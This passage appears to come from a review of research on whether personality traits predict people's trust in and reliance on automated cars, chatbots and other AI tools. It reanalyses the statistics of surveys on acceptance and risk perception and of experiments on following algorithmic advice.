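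A better test would randomly assign some participants to receive reassuring information just before the drive. If anxiety links self-esteem to trust, the information should reduce anxiety and increase trust, most among people with low self-esteem.

### Adding personality to a model of technology acceptance

Other researchers add personality to models of why people adopt technology. The best known of these models is the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology. Its second version, UTAUT2, predicts people's intention to use a product from beliefs such as how useful and enjoyable it would be. These researchers treat personality as a possible source of those beliefs.

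Nordhoff and Lehtonen applied the model to conditionally automated cars, which drive themselves in some situations but can ask the driver to take over. In February 2021, 9,339 drivers in Brazil, China, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Russia, the UK and the US answered their questionnaire. The researchers supplemented the standard beliefs with trust in the car and "driver engagement", a willingness to keep monitoring the car and respond to its requests.

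The beliefs accounted for 72% of the variance in intention to use such a car. The Big Five together accounted for only 7% to 10% of the variance in each belief, and every path from a trait to a belief was weaker than .25. Neuroticism had the strongest path to trust (−.20), followed by conscientiousness (−.17). Agreeableness, the most consistent predictor in the surveys of AI attitudes, had no relationship with trust (.00).

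Neuroticism shows why the separate paths are worth examining. Multiplying the published coefficients gives these indirect effects on intention:

| Belief about the car | Neuroticism to belief | Belief to intention | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would trust it | −.20 | .39 | −.08 |
| It would be useful | .07 | .34 | .02 |
| It would bring status and pride | .09 | .46 | .04 |
| It would be enjoyable | .04 | .31 | .01 |
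| I would keep monitoring it | −.23 | −.17 | .04 |
| I could learn to use it | −.05 | .08 | .00 |

The total is about .03, close to the simple correlation between neuroticism and intention (.02). Neurotic drivers trusted the car less, but their other answers almost exactly offset the effect of lower trust on intention. A researcher who looked only at intention would conclude that neuroticism was irrelevant.

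The sizes of the paths to intention are less reliable than their signs. The beliefs correlate with each other at up to .73. Given these correlations, the published coefficients would explain about 180% of the variance in intention, which is impossible. The model probably treated the beliefs as unrelated except through the traits, which would inflate all the coefficients in the third column by a similar proportion.

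The questionnaire may also have created some of the pattern. Each trait ended up with a single item, and the one for neuroticism was about getting nervous easily. Trust and driver engagement, the two beliefs most strongly related to neuroticism, were the only ones measured entirely with reverse-scored statements, such as "I would be suspicious of conditionally automated cars". Someone who tends to agree with every statement will seem nervous, distrustful and unwilling to monitor the car, but also convinced that it would be useful. The table shows this same pattern, apart from the small path to learning. Longer personality scales with both positive and negative items would help rule out this explanation.

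#### Differences between countries

The upper limit of .25 holds only when all nine countries are combined. In China, the path from neuroticism to trust was −.57, and the Big Five accounted for 37% of the variance in trust. In the other countries, the path ranged from −.08 to −.24, and the traits accounted for 2% to 11%. By Nordhoff and Lehtonen's own figures, neuroticism affected trust most strongly in China, although they write at one point that the effect was strongest in Brazil.

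The path was negative and statistically significant in all nine countries. The size of the Chinese result is harder to interpret because it could reflect a real difference between drivers, a difference in how people in China answered the reverse-scored items, or a translation that brought "nervous" closer in meaning to "hesitant".

#### Should designers take personality into account?

Nordhoff and Lehtonen conclude from the small effects that designing these cars around customers' personalities may do little for trust and acceptance, but they also advise manufacturers to accommodate neurotic users, especially in Brazil. The first conclusion fits the combined results better. Even a path coefficient of −.20 leaves so much variation that many nervous drivers will trust the car more than many calm ones.

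But the size of a trait's effect does not directly show whether tailoring a design to that trait would be useful. Suppose a display explaining each maneuver reassures nervous drivers and annoys calm ones. Tailoring the display would then be useful even if both groups had trusted the car equally at the start. A survey about a car that nobody has driven cannot test for such a difference, because everyone is judging the same description.

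### Propensity and trust in ChatGPT

The Karg studies apply a similar model to a chatbot. In *Propensity Matters*, Karg, Ritz and Asprion (2025) surveyed 105 people who had used ChatGPT, all but one of them students at a Swiss university. The survey used Körber's questionnaire to measure trust in ChatGPT, propensity to trust, and three beliefs from Lee and See: how well the system performs, how understandable its process is, and whether its developers have good purposes.

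In the model Karg and colleagues had planned, the three beliefs and propensity each influenced trust, and trust influenced the intention to use ChatGPT. This model fitted badly (SRMR = .188), so they looked for the missing paths that would most improve the fit and added three, from propensity to each belief. The new model fitted very well (SRMR = .038), but its fit is weak evidence because they had chosen the paths to match the data. They acknowledge that the search makes the significance of the paths hard to interpret.

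In *Trust in AI Revisited* (2026), Karg, Jäger and Asprion therefore gave the same questions to a new sample of 97 employees of a large Swiss bank.

| Path | Students | Bank employees |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity to performance | .55 | .56 |
| Propensity to process | .38 | .33 |
| Propensity to purpose | .25 | .35 |
| Performance to trust | .38 | .22 (not significant) |
| Process to trust | .13 (not significant) | .01 (not significant) |
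| Purpose to trust | .21 | .30 |
| Propensity to trust in ChatGPT | .26 | .34 |
| Trust to intention | .33 | .40 |

All three added paths were significant again, so they are unlikely to have arisen by chance in the first sample. The total effect of propensity on trust, direct plus indirect, was .57 in both groups. The two studies differ mainly in how much of that effect passes through beliefs about performance.

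Karg and colleagues emphasize the weaker path from performance to trust among the bank employees. They suggest that people who could not use ChatGPT at work had fewer chances to judge it, and so relied more on their general disposition. This is possible, but the difference between .38 and .22 is only about one standard error, and chance alone would often produce a gap that large.

The model fitted the data from bank employees less well (SRMR = .154). It leaves out only the direct paths from propensity and the three beliefs to intention, so any misfit must come from omitting those paths. Bank employees may, for example, intend to use ChatGPT because it performs well, whether or not they trust it. Karg and colleagues also point out that using a chatbot may involve too little risk for trust to matter much. A student who asks for help with an essay plan can ignore a bad answer.

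#### Does propensity shape the beliefs?

The path from propensity to performance is the strongest in both studies, but its direction is also the most doubtful. Everyone in the student sample had already used ChatGPT. In the companion analysis described below, the propensity items referred to AI systems instead of automated ones. A student who finds ChatGPT reliable may conclude that AI systems in general work well, in which case the belief about ChatGPT would influence the propensity. Körber's items for propensity and performance are also similar, since both concern whether something works well or dependably.

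Karg and colleagues infer from the student results that an AI system, and hence its developer, may have less influence on perceived trustworthiness than the user's disposition does, but their studies cannot support that comparison because all the participants rated ChatGPT. When McGrath and colleagues varied how well a system had performed, performance explained far more of the intention to rely on it than propensity did. The lack of a link between process and trust in Karg and colleagues' studies also does not show that explanations are useless, because the quality of explanations did not vary.

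Karg, Jäger and Asprion (2025), in *Trusting the Machine*, examined the first step in these models, from personality traits to trust. Their sample matches the student sample above in size, average age and number of men and women, and is almost certainly the same one. After they removed eight outliers, the Big Five explained 15.2% of the variance in propensity to trust AI, or 10.5% after adjustment for the number of predictors. More neurotic students were less ready to trust AI (β = −.29), as were more conscientious ones (β = −.26). The other three traits had no significant effect.

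Karg and colleagues write that they chose regression over correlation because theory allows them to assume a causal relationship, but regression does not provide evidence that the relationship is causal.

Even if the causal directions are all correct, neuroticism would have only a weak effect on intention through propensity and trust. The path from neuroticism to propensity is −.29, the total effect of propensity on trust is .57, and the path from trust to intention is .33. The product is about −.05, so through this route neuroticism would account for roughly 0.3% of the variance in students' intention to use ChatGPT.

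## Do traits add anything once risk and benefit judgements are known?

Path models assume that a trait affects people's response to a system mainly by changing what they believe about it. If so, a personality test should add little once a researcher knows how a person judges the system. McGrath and colleagues found something like this for the propensity to trust machines, but the trust item in their model was almost a paraphrase of the intention it predicted. Judgements of risk and benefit look like a fairer comparison, since a person can think a surgical robot dangerous and still want it to perform the surgery.

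### Measuring what a trait adds

Researchers usually test this with hierarchical regression, in which they enter predictors in steps, as McGrath and colleagues did. Incremental validity is the rise in R² when the trait enters:

ΔR² = R² with the trait − R² without it

When the second step adds a single trait, the same quantity can be written as

ΔR² = β²(1 − R²ₜ)

where β is the trait's standardised weight in the larger model and R²ₜ is the share of the trait's own variance that the earlier predictors account for. A trait adds little if its weight is small, or if the earlier predictors nearly duplicate it.

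The variance a trait adds depends heavily on the order in which predictors are entered. Suppose again that openness correlates .20 with valence, perceived benefit correlates .60 with valence, and openness and benefit correlate .25. If openness is entered first, it explains 4% of the variance. If it is entered after benefit, its weight is .053 and it adds .053² × (1 − .25²) = .003, or 0.3%. Any explained variance that predictors share is attributed to the one entered first, so a claim that a trait "adds 4%" means little without knowing which predictors were entered before it. Scholz and colleagues found that propensity to trust machines added up to 10 percentage points to the variance explained by a personality test, but the earlier predictors in that analysis were other traits, not judgements of a system.

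### Rating 71 possible futures

One way to define risk is to multiply the probability of each bad outcome by its severity, but this is hard to do for a technology whose effects nobody can yet calculate. In the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein instead asked people to rate how risky and how beneficial various technologies seemed. This psychometric approach measures risk as people judge it. Researchers have since applied it to nuclear power, genetically modified food and climate change.

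In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 people in Germany, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender and education. As in the team's smaller comparison of Germany and China, each person rated 15 of 71 statements about AI in ten years' time, and the team converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. Participants rated each statement for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and valence.

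| In ten years, AI… | Risk | Benefit | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| improves our health | 5.2 | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 20.9 | 32.3 | 16.0 |
| is humorous | −22.5 | −6.9 | 9.6 |
| drives cars independently | 36.1 | 22.3 | 3.6 |
| decides on medical treatments | 45.9 | 5.8 | −15.1 |
| creates valuable works of art | −11.2 | −37.6 | −16.0 |
| is misused by criminals | 68.4 | −27.0 | −66.1 |

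Only 16 of the 71 statements had a positive average valence, and the overall average was −19.7. This partly reflects the choice of statements, since few people would welcome AI that destroys humanity or decides about their death.

Brauner and colleagues then predicted each scenario's average valence from its average risk and benefit. The weights were −.490 for risk and .672 for benefit, and the model explained 96.5% of the variance. These figures come from the 2025 journal version; the preprint's abstract gives slightly different values (−.504, .710 and 96.4%). A scenario's average likelihood was not significantly related to its valence.

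For self-driving cars, for example, the risk rating contributes −.490 × 36.1 = −17.7 points and the benefit rating contributes .672 × 22.3 = 15.0. The two nearly cancel, and the German respondents did rate self-driving cars as close to neutral.

### Differences between scenarios and differences between people

The 96.5% figure refers to variation between scenarios. It helps explain why Germans prefer AI in health care to AI in warfare, but not why one German likes AI more than another. Dolan (2025) writes in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks* that risk and benefit explained over 96% of the variation in how people evaluated each scenario, which readers could easily take to be about differences between people.

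Traits could not contribute to that figure, because each scenario's score is an average of about 230 people's ratings and the researchers assigned scenarios at random. The people who rated warfare were therefore about as open, anxious and interested in technology as those who rated health care. Averaging also cancels most of the random error in individual answers, which is one reason the percentage is so high.

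To study differences between people, Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's ratings across the 15 scenarios that person saw. At this level, risk correlated −.639 with benefit and −.749 with valence, and benefit correlated .869 with valence. The formula for two predictors then gives these weights:

- Risk: (−.749 + .869 × .639) / (1 − .639²) = −.33
- Benefit: (.869 − .749 × .639) / (1 − .639²) = .66

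Together, risk and benefit judgements explain 82% of the variance in valence between people. The paper doesn't report the weights or the 82%, but both can be calculated from its correlations.

#### What readiness adds to age and gender

Brauner and colleagues did run a hierarchical regression on people, but with different first predictors. They entered age and gender, then technology readiness and AI readiness, which is how well people think they understand AI and can use it.

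| Variance explained in | Age and gender | Added by the two readiness measures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | .041 | .018 | .059 |
| Perceived benefit | .036 | .061 | .097 |
| Valence | .026 | .042 | .067 |

Readiness therefore added between 1.8 and 6.1 percentage points. Technology readiness and familiarity with AI were, as Dolan says, the strongest individual predictors of a positive attitude, but the other individual predictors were weak. Openness was related only to how likely people thought the scenarios were (.136), and general self-efficacy was not significantly related to any of the ratings.

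#### What readiness adds to risk and benefit

The paper never enters readiness after risk and benefit, but its correlations are enough to do so for one characteristic at a time. If a trait adds nothing to the two judgements, its correlation with valence should equal what passes through them. Technology readiness correlated −.152 with perceived risk and .233 with perceived benefit, so its expected correlation with valence is

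(−.33 × −.152) + (.66 × .233) = .204

The observed correlation was .207. The table gives the same calculation, none of which appears in the paper, for two other characteristics.

| Characteristic | Expected correlation with valence | Observed correlation | Variance added to risk and benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology readiness | .204 | .207 | less than 0.01% |
| AI readiness | .239 | .223 | 0.02% |
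| Age | −.185 | −.146 | 0.16% |

Technology readiness accounts for 4.3% of the differences in valence on its own, but practically none once perceived risk and benefit are taken into account. Perceived benefit accounts for about three-quarters of its correlation with valence, and perceived risk for the rest. People who are comfortable with technology therefore view AI more favourably mostly because they see more use in it.

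Technology readiness is unlikely to make a larger contribution that the study missed by chance. With 1,100 people, the 95% confidence interval for its weight runs from about −.02 to .03, and even a weight of .03 would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the variance explained. Age, however, keeps a small positive weight of about .04, so older people valued AI very slightly more than their own risk and benefit ratings would suggest.

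Brauner and colleagues report the correlation between risk and valence as −.749 in their text but −.711 in their table. Using −.711 lowers the variance that risk and benefit explain from 82% to 80%, but the expected correlation for technology readiness is still about .20.

### Are risk and benefit ratings too close to the outcome?

The correlation of .869 between "useful" and "positive" is high enough to suspect that the two ratings measure the same thing. People may have one general feeling about AI and express it as low risk, high benefit and positive value. In that case, the calculation above shows only that a trait doesn't improve the prediction of an outcome when another measure of that outcome is already known.

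Alhakami and Slovic (1994), cited by Brauner and colleagues, found that people who see a technology as risky tend to see less benefit in it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern across many technologies. A technology need not be less useful because it is risky. Surgery and aviation are both useful and dangerous, and people who judged risk and benefit separately could easily say so.

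The German correlations allow a rough check. Suppose valence measures the general feeling almost perfectly, and that risk and benefit are two less accurate measures of it. Risk and benefit should then correlate at the product of their correlations with valence:

−.749 × .869 = −.65

The observed figure was −.639. (With −.711 in place of −.749, the expected figure is −.62.) Among people who valued AI equally, how risky they found it was therefore almost unrelated to how useful they found it, as the one-feeling explanation predicts. Across scenarios, the same calculation gives −.72, far from the observed correlation of −.524. Germans as a group clearly distinguish between risk and benefit. They rated a humorous AI as safe but not useful, and AI medical diagnosis as useful but somewhat risky. An individual's average ratings, however, may mostly reflect whether that person likes AI.

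However, the ratings are not completely interchangeable. If readiness were related to perceived benefit only through the general feeling, the two should correlate at .207 × .869 = .18. The actual correlation was .233, and the gap is wider for AI readiness (.274 against an expected .19). With 1,100 people, neither gap is likely to be due to chance. People who understand AI apparently see more uses for it than their overall liking would predict, so the benefit ratings contain at least some information that the general feeling does not.

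The form of the survey probably strengthened the correlations too. Participants answered the questions about each scenario together, on the same kind of six-point scale. The median time for the whole survey was 9.8 minutes, which is less than eight seconds for each of the 75 ratings even if the other questions took no time. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that the survey captures quick impressions instead of careful assessments. They also dropped a fifth rating, of harm to society, because it correlated .928 with personal risk. People who had thought hard about both would surely have found more cases where AI threatened society but not themselves.

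The ratings also depended partly on which topics a participant happened to draw. Someone who drew warfare, crime and surveillance would give high risk, low benefit and low value ratings whatever their personality. This strengthens the correlations among the ratings without adding any variation that traits could explain.

All of this biases the comparison against traits. The readiness questions used different wording and asked about the respondent, so they gained much less from the shared format. Risk and benefit also explained 82% of the variance, and part of the remaining 18% is random error, which no trait could predict. The German result is good evidence that readiness does not affect valence independently of people's other impressions of AI, but poor evidence that readiness is unimportant.

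### Delegating tasks to AI agents

Asking about specific tasks reduces the problem of general feelings, because the same person can answer very differently for different tasks. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) did this for AI agents, programs that can carry out a task for the user instead of only giving advice, in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. Their 289 US participants, all of whom had used AI before, each rated one task from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

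The average was 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. A person's general attitude to AI is the same in both areas, so it cannot explain why she would let an agent book her flights but not give her emotional support.

The researchers then used judgements of the task and characteristics of the person as predictors in a single model. Each weight below is the expected change in the 0–4 answer for a one-point difference on that predictor.

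| Predictor | Weight | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in an AI agent to do this task | .473 | .420 to .526 |
| Wanting AI to lead in a human-AI team | .200 | .140 to .260 |
| Having used AI for this task | .164 | .075 to .253 |
| Expecting to save money | .074 | .034 to .113 |
| Worry that life would be less fulfilling | −.077 | −.120 to −.034 |
| Privacy concern | .003 | −.036 to .043 |
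| General attitude to AI | .028 | −.046 to .102 |

General attitude to AI (p = .468), self-rated knowledge of AI and frequency of use all had non-significant weights. The interval for general attitude, calculated here from its standard error, is fairly wide and includes .10, but even that would be only about a fifth of the weight for trust in the agent. Wheeler and colleagues also cite earlier research in which judgements of AI in a particular context were better predictors of intentions to use it than global attitudes were.

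If an attitude to AI adds so little, openness or neuroticism would probably add less, though the study did not measure either. However, the comparison somewhat favours trust over general attitude. Wheeler and colleagues had up to nine trust ratings from each person but only one attitude score, so they could estimate the effect of trust much more precisely. Their sample was also favourable to AI (62% had a positive or very positive attitude), which left less variation for attitude to explain. They checked their main results with a second model that left out general attitude, so the finding about attitude comes from one analysis.

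Trust also still overlaps with the outcome, because someone who trusts an agent completely to do a task will tend to want it to do most of the task. The less obvious predictors, expecting to save money and worrying about a less fulfilling life, are more informative here. Both are beliefs about consequences, and each still had a modest weight alongside trust.

### Support for regulating AI

Support for regulation is a less direct measure of whether people like AI, because it also depends on what they think of governments and companies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults. The two outcomes were support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced systems, such as AI smarter than humans. The survey asked about trust in governments, AI companies, and kinds of AI such as chatbots and robots.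 It also asked about the perceived risk of human extinction and of harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations.

| Step | R², slowing AI | R², banning AI |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, politics and exposure to AI | .08 | .06 |
| Adding trust | .28 | .20 |
| Adding perceived risk | .46 | .46 |

Trust seems to add 20 percentage points to the explained variance in support for slowing AI and 14 points for bans, but the analysis entered trust before perceived risk and so credited trust with any variance that both explain. In the published correlations, perceived risk correlated .60 with support for slowing AI and .64 with support for bans, so on its own it explains 36% and 41% of the variance. If perceived risk were entered first, trust, demographics, politics and exposure together could add at most about 10 and 5 points.

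Trust kept some of its predictive weight after perceived risk was added to the model. The weight of trust in AI on support for slowing development shrank from −.37 to −.18, and trust in companies no longer predicted support for bans. The weight of trust in government changed less, from .23 to .16 for slowing AI and from .20 to .12 for bans.

A predictor can add something even when its simple correlation with an outcome is close to zero. Trust in government had simple correlations close to zero with both outcomes. People who trusted government also tended to trust AI and AI companies, and those kinds of trust went with less support for regulation. When Bullock and colleagues compared people with equal trust in AI and AI companies, those who trusted government more also supported regulation more.

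The result for government trust should be read with caution because two of the three questions in the measure asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is a belief about regulation more than a general readiness to trust. With only the question that mentioned trust, the weight fell to .08 for both outcomes. None of these trust measures is a measure of personality. The study does show that judgements of risk leave more unexplained when the outcome is a policy. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) reports a compatible result from a 2023 German survey, in which support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the planned European rules were adequate.

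### When trust and perceived risk rise together

The closest test of a general trust disposition alongside both risk and benefit judgements comes from China. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) reports household interviews with 10,294 adults between October 2024 and February 2025. Interviewers measured trust disposition with the six-item version of Scholz and colleagues' propensity scale and asked about the general benefits and risks of AI. They also asked how acceptable people found eleven applications, from household robots to virtual companions. The main analysis covers 6,617 people because the researchers excluded those who answered "do not know" to key questions.

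This design separates the judgements from the outcome better than the German one. Perceived benefit correlated .49 with acceptance, compared with .869 with valence in the German study, so there was more variance left for a trait to explain.

The researchers divided propensity into four parts: trusting stance (a general readiness to trust automated technology) and beliefs that such technology is competent, well-meaning and honest. All four still predicted acceptance when perceived risk, perceived benefit and self-rated AI literacy were included in the model. Their weights were small, from .02 to .06, compared with .30 for perceived benefit. The weights appear to be in raw scale points, so a person one point higher on the seven-point measure of trusting stance would be .03 points higher on acceptance.

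With a sample this large, tiny contributions become statistically significant. The variance that one predictor adds can be recovered from its test statistic t:

ΔR² = t²(1 − R²) / df

where df is roughly the number of people. The published p-value of .003 for trusting stance corresponds to a t of about 3. With an R² of .32, trusting stance adds about 0.1 percentage points, and the belief that the technology is well-meaning adds slightly less. AI literacy was far more important, with a weight of .28, almost as large as that of perceived benefit. People who felt able to use AI accepted it more even when they saw the same benefits and risks as others, which is the clearest case in these studies of a personal characteristic that judgements do not absorb. It is a self-rated skill, though, and people who already accept AI have had more chance to acquire it.

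#### Is trust vigilant?

Surprisingly, people with a more trusting stance saw slightly more risk in AI as well as slightly more benefit. People who saw more risk were also a little more willing to accept AI (r = .11). *Beyond Risk Reduction* calls this "vigilant trust" and proposes that people who are open to a technology pay more attention to it, and so learn about its dangers as well as its uses.

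A more mundane explanation is a habit of agreeing with every statement, which would raise scores on trust, benefit and risk alike. There is a hint of this in the survey's propensity scale, which has two items on competence, one positive and one about being wary. After reverse-scoring, they correlated at only .13. The researchers dropped the wary item, arguing that it measured something else. They may be right, but the remaining trust items were all positively worded, which left no protection against a habit of agreeing.

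Agreement cannot fully explain this, because people who thought automated technology well-meaning saw clearly less risk (−.20). Different parts of propensity can therefore affect perceived risk in opposite directions, and a total propensity score would hide both effects. The link between risk and acceptance is less certain, because it was positive for the best-known AI products but not significant for the least-known ones.

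Different answer formats may explain part of the contrast with Germany. The German participants rated each scenario between opposites such as "useless" and "useful", which makes it easy to express one overall feeling and so makes the correlation between risk and benefit ratings more negative. The Chinese participants rated their agreement with separate statements, and a tendency to agree makes that correlation more positive. Researchers could test this explanation by giving both formats to the same people.

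Both *Beyond Risk Reduction* and Bullock and colleagues looked for bias from asking everything in one survey, using the standard check of whether a single factor accounts for more than half the variance in all the answers. It did not in either survey (21.5% and 37%). This is weak reassurance, since a shared format can inflate correlations considerably while accounting for much less than half the variance. Bullock and colleagues note that the only real remedy is to take the outcome from an independent source.

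### Why a trait can matter without adding anything

If comfort with technology leads people to see more benefit in AI, and seeing more benefit leads them to value it, then technology readiness will add nothing to the prediction of attitudes once perceived benefit is known, because its effect runs entirely through perceived benefit. The path models predict this zero increment, so it can't count as evidence against them. Similarly, a doctor who has measured a patient's lung function may learn little more about their breathlessness by asking whether they smoke, even if smoking caused the lung damage.

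It also can't count as strong evidence for them. If people first like or dislike AI and then choose risk and benefit ratings to match, readiness would again add almost nothing, this time because the ratings result from the attitude. In that case, a campaign that changed people's beliefs about benefits might not change the attitude much. Brauner told Dolan that highlighting tangible benefits may do more for acceptance than trying to reduce risks. That advice assumes that the judgements come before the attitude, which a survey taken at one time cannot establish.

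How much a trait adds to prediction depends on what else is known. A hospital that has already asked its nurses how useful and how risky they find a new decision aid gains nothing from also measuring their technology readiness. Before the hospital has chosen a system, the nurses have nothing specific to judge, and readiness may be the best predictor available, though a correlation of .207 is too weak to predict much about any one nurse.

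Traits might also change how much weight people give each judgement. Two people may see the same risk in a driverless taxi, but only one may care enough to refuse it. The usual ΔR² test misses this because it assumes that everyone gives risk the same weight. Brauner and colleagues provide some reason to doubt that assumption. They compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public and found that the experts gave risk less weight relative to benefit. Experts differ from the public in knowledge, occupation and probably personality, so the comparison does not show which trait, if any, is responsible.

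Researchers could test for such an effect by adding the product of a trait and perceived risk to the model and checking whether R² rises. Neither the main German study nor any of the studies of delegation, regulation or acceptance did this. However, Brauner and colleagues have made their raw data public, so researchers could run the test for technology readiness, openness and willingness to take risks without a new survey.

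## Experiments and observed use: do traits predict reliance?

Almost all the outcomes discussed so far are self-reports of whether people liked AI, trusted a car or would follow an assistant's recommendation. Reliance is behavior, which researchers can measure by counting how often someone hands a decision to a machine, follows its advice, checks on it or takes back control. To test whether a trait predicts reliance, they also need to measure the trait before people encounter the system.

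### Trust before and after use

In 2008, Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen published an experiment whose design others have since borrowed. They had 255 students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons, with the option of using an automatic detector, and asked the same six questions about trust before and after the task. The students had not yet used the detector when they first answered, so those answers mostly reflected their existing traits and attitudes. Their later answers also reflected how the detector had performed. Merritt and Ilgen called the first measure dispositional trust and the second history-based trust.

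The questions were identical, so wording could not explain any difference between the two scores. The scores related differently to other variables, which suggests that they measured two separate things. Merritt and Ilgen also varied the detector's qualities, so they could compare people who had used equally good detectors. These people still saw the detectors differently, and their perceptions accounted for 52% of the variance in trust beyond the detector's actual qualities. Trust after use therefore depended heavily on how each person saw the detector, which leaves less for a general readiness to trust machines to explain.

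Dispositions still helped to shape those perceptions, and Merritt and Ilgen concluded that knowing a person's extraversion and propensity to trust machines could improve predictions of who would use the detector.

A later baggage-screening experiment with 225 people suggests one way that propensity can still matter. Participants searched 200 images using an aid whose reliability varied. Those who expected automation to be trustworthy were more sensitive to changes in the aid's reliability. A trusting person may trust a good machine more than others do and lose more trust when it gets worse. McGrath and colleagues' results for the medical app look similar, with propensity related to trust in the good version but not in the bad one. A study that pools good and bad machines would average their results and could report almost no effect of propensity.

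In *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, Drzakowski (2005) gave 253 Michigan State University undergraduates the same kind of task. She separated the decision to use the automatic screener from the decision to check its work once it was on. Trust in the screener and liking for it predicted both decisions, but extraversion and conscientiousness predicted neither. Ilgen worked at the same university and the samples are nearly the same size, so the two experiments may share participants and should not count as independent evidence.

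### Leaving a diagnosis to software

The most thorough test of whether traits predict behaviour used a medical task. In *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, Hass (2019) showed 244 students 100 photographs of skin, some showing cancer. For each photograph, students chose whether to judge it themselves or leave it to software that was right 60% of the time. They had first completed questionnaires on the Big Five, self-efficacy, locus of control, risk-taking and trust in people. They rated their trust in the software after five practice images and again at the end.

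| Measure | Correlation with the share of images left to the software |
|---|---|
| Openness | .02 |
| Conscientiousness | .08 |
| Extraversion | .06 |
| Agreeableness | −.04 |
| Neuroticism | −.09 |
| Trust in people | .09 |
| Trust items from the complacency-potential scale | .16 |
| Jian scale, reworded to ask about automation in general | .06 |
| Trust in the software, before the task | .14 |
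| Trust in the software, after the task | .62 |

None of the personality correlations is significant, even though students varied widely in how much they relied on the software. On average they left a little over a third of the images to it, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The measure of behaviour adds up 100 decisions, so it isn't especially noisy. For neuroticism, which has the largest correlation of the five, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.22 to .03, which leaves room for a weak effect but not a strong one.

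Self-efficacy and a sense of being in control of one's life together explained 9% of the variance in students' answers to the trust items from the complacency scale, but neither trait predicted use.

Students rated their trust in the particular system after 100 rounds of choosing, so the .62 does not prove that this trust drives reliance. Someone who has just left 80 images to the software may conclude that they must trust it. The choices also affected what students could learn. Those who judged an image themselves saw the correct answer but not the answer the software would have given, so a student who avoided the software from the start had little chance to find out how good it was.

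Students' desire to master the task themselves was a stronger influence on use than their initial trust. Initial trust explained 2% of the variance in use, and adding the desire for mastery raised this to 37%. Hass measured that desire after the task too, so it may partly be an explanation students gave for their own behaviour. The explanation is still plausible, because a student can think the software is perfectly competent and also want to learn to spot a melanoma.

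Hass regards the students as somewhat resistant to the software, because untrained people in an earlier study had done worse than 60% on 56 of the 100 images. That seems a little harsh, since the students were right on 67% of the images they kept for themselves, a higher rate than the software's. They may have kept the easy ones, in which case their choices were sensible.

### Following advice in a card game

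Sharan and Romano (2020), in *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust*, compared advice from people with advice from AI. Their 171 volunteers completed questionnaires on the Big Five and locus of control, then played an online card game. In each of ten rounds, they saw four numbered cards and guessed whether a fifth, face down, was higher or lower than the fourth. About a third played without advice. The others saw an arrow pointing to one of the answers, which supposedly came from either earlier players or an AI algorithm. The researchers had actually generated both the suggestions and the feedback after each guess at random.

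The Big Five did not predict how often players agreed with the suggestions. More neurotic players said they trusted the suggestions less (β = −.25), although this was significant only when locus of control was also in the model. Sharan and Romano emphasise that players with a stronger sense of control followed the suggestions less, but the p-value for this result was .083, which most researchers would call non-significant.

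A bigger problem is that the behavioural scores give no sign that anyone followed the advice. With two possible answers and random suggestions, a player who ignored every suggestion would still agree with about five of the ten, and the observed average was 4.8. If the game drew new suggestions for each player, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.58, and the observed one was 1.36. If no one relied on the advice, there were no differences in reliance for a trait to predict.

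The same problem affects the comparison between the AI and other people. Players agreed with the AI in 5.02 rounds and with other people in 4.58, which Sharan and Romano interpret as a preference for algorithms. But people who ignored the AI would get the same score of 5.02. The p-value of .043 also comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about .085. The stated trust ratings are better evidence of a preference, with players rating the supposed AI somewhat higher than other people (2.53 against 2.16 out of 5).

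People can make little use of advice even when it has some value. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people doing an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what the participants believed was another person. Many participants disregarded both.

### Recruiters and a wrong recommendation

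*Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022) reports an experiment with 694 experienced professionals in France who screen job applications at work. Each read an advertisement for a human-resources manager and two CVs, one of which clearly suited the job better. Some recruiters received no recommendation. The others received one from either a human expert or a recruitment algorithm, and for about half of them it favored the weaker candidate.

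Recruiters said they trusted the expert more than the algorithm, even when both were wrong. Their rankings went the other way.

| Recommendation | Recruiters who ranked the weaker candidate first |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| Human expert, wrong | 40.0% |
| Algorithm, wrong | 55.4% |

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux compare this to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's mistakes without enough checking. They also suggest, more charitably, that recruiters may have assumed the algorithm had noticed something in the CVs that they themselves had missed. A source can influence people for that reason even if they don't think it especially trustworthy.

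Propensity to trust such systems strongly predicted how much recruiters later said they trusted the algorithm's recommendation. None of the Big Five traits predicted this trust across the whole group. But among recruiters who received the wrong recommendation, those who were more extraverted trusted it more (r = .21) and those who were more neurotic trusted it less (r = −.19).

Conscientiousness was the one trait that stood out as a predictor of behaviour. More conscientious recruiters were less likely to rank the weaker candidate first when the algorithm had recommended that person. Each extra point on the conscientiousness scale multiplied the odds of this error by .72, which would lower a 55% chance to about 47%. Surprisingly, more experienced recruiters were more likely to follow the algorithm's wrong recommendation.

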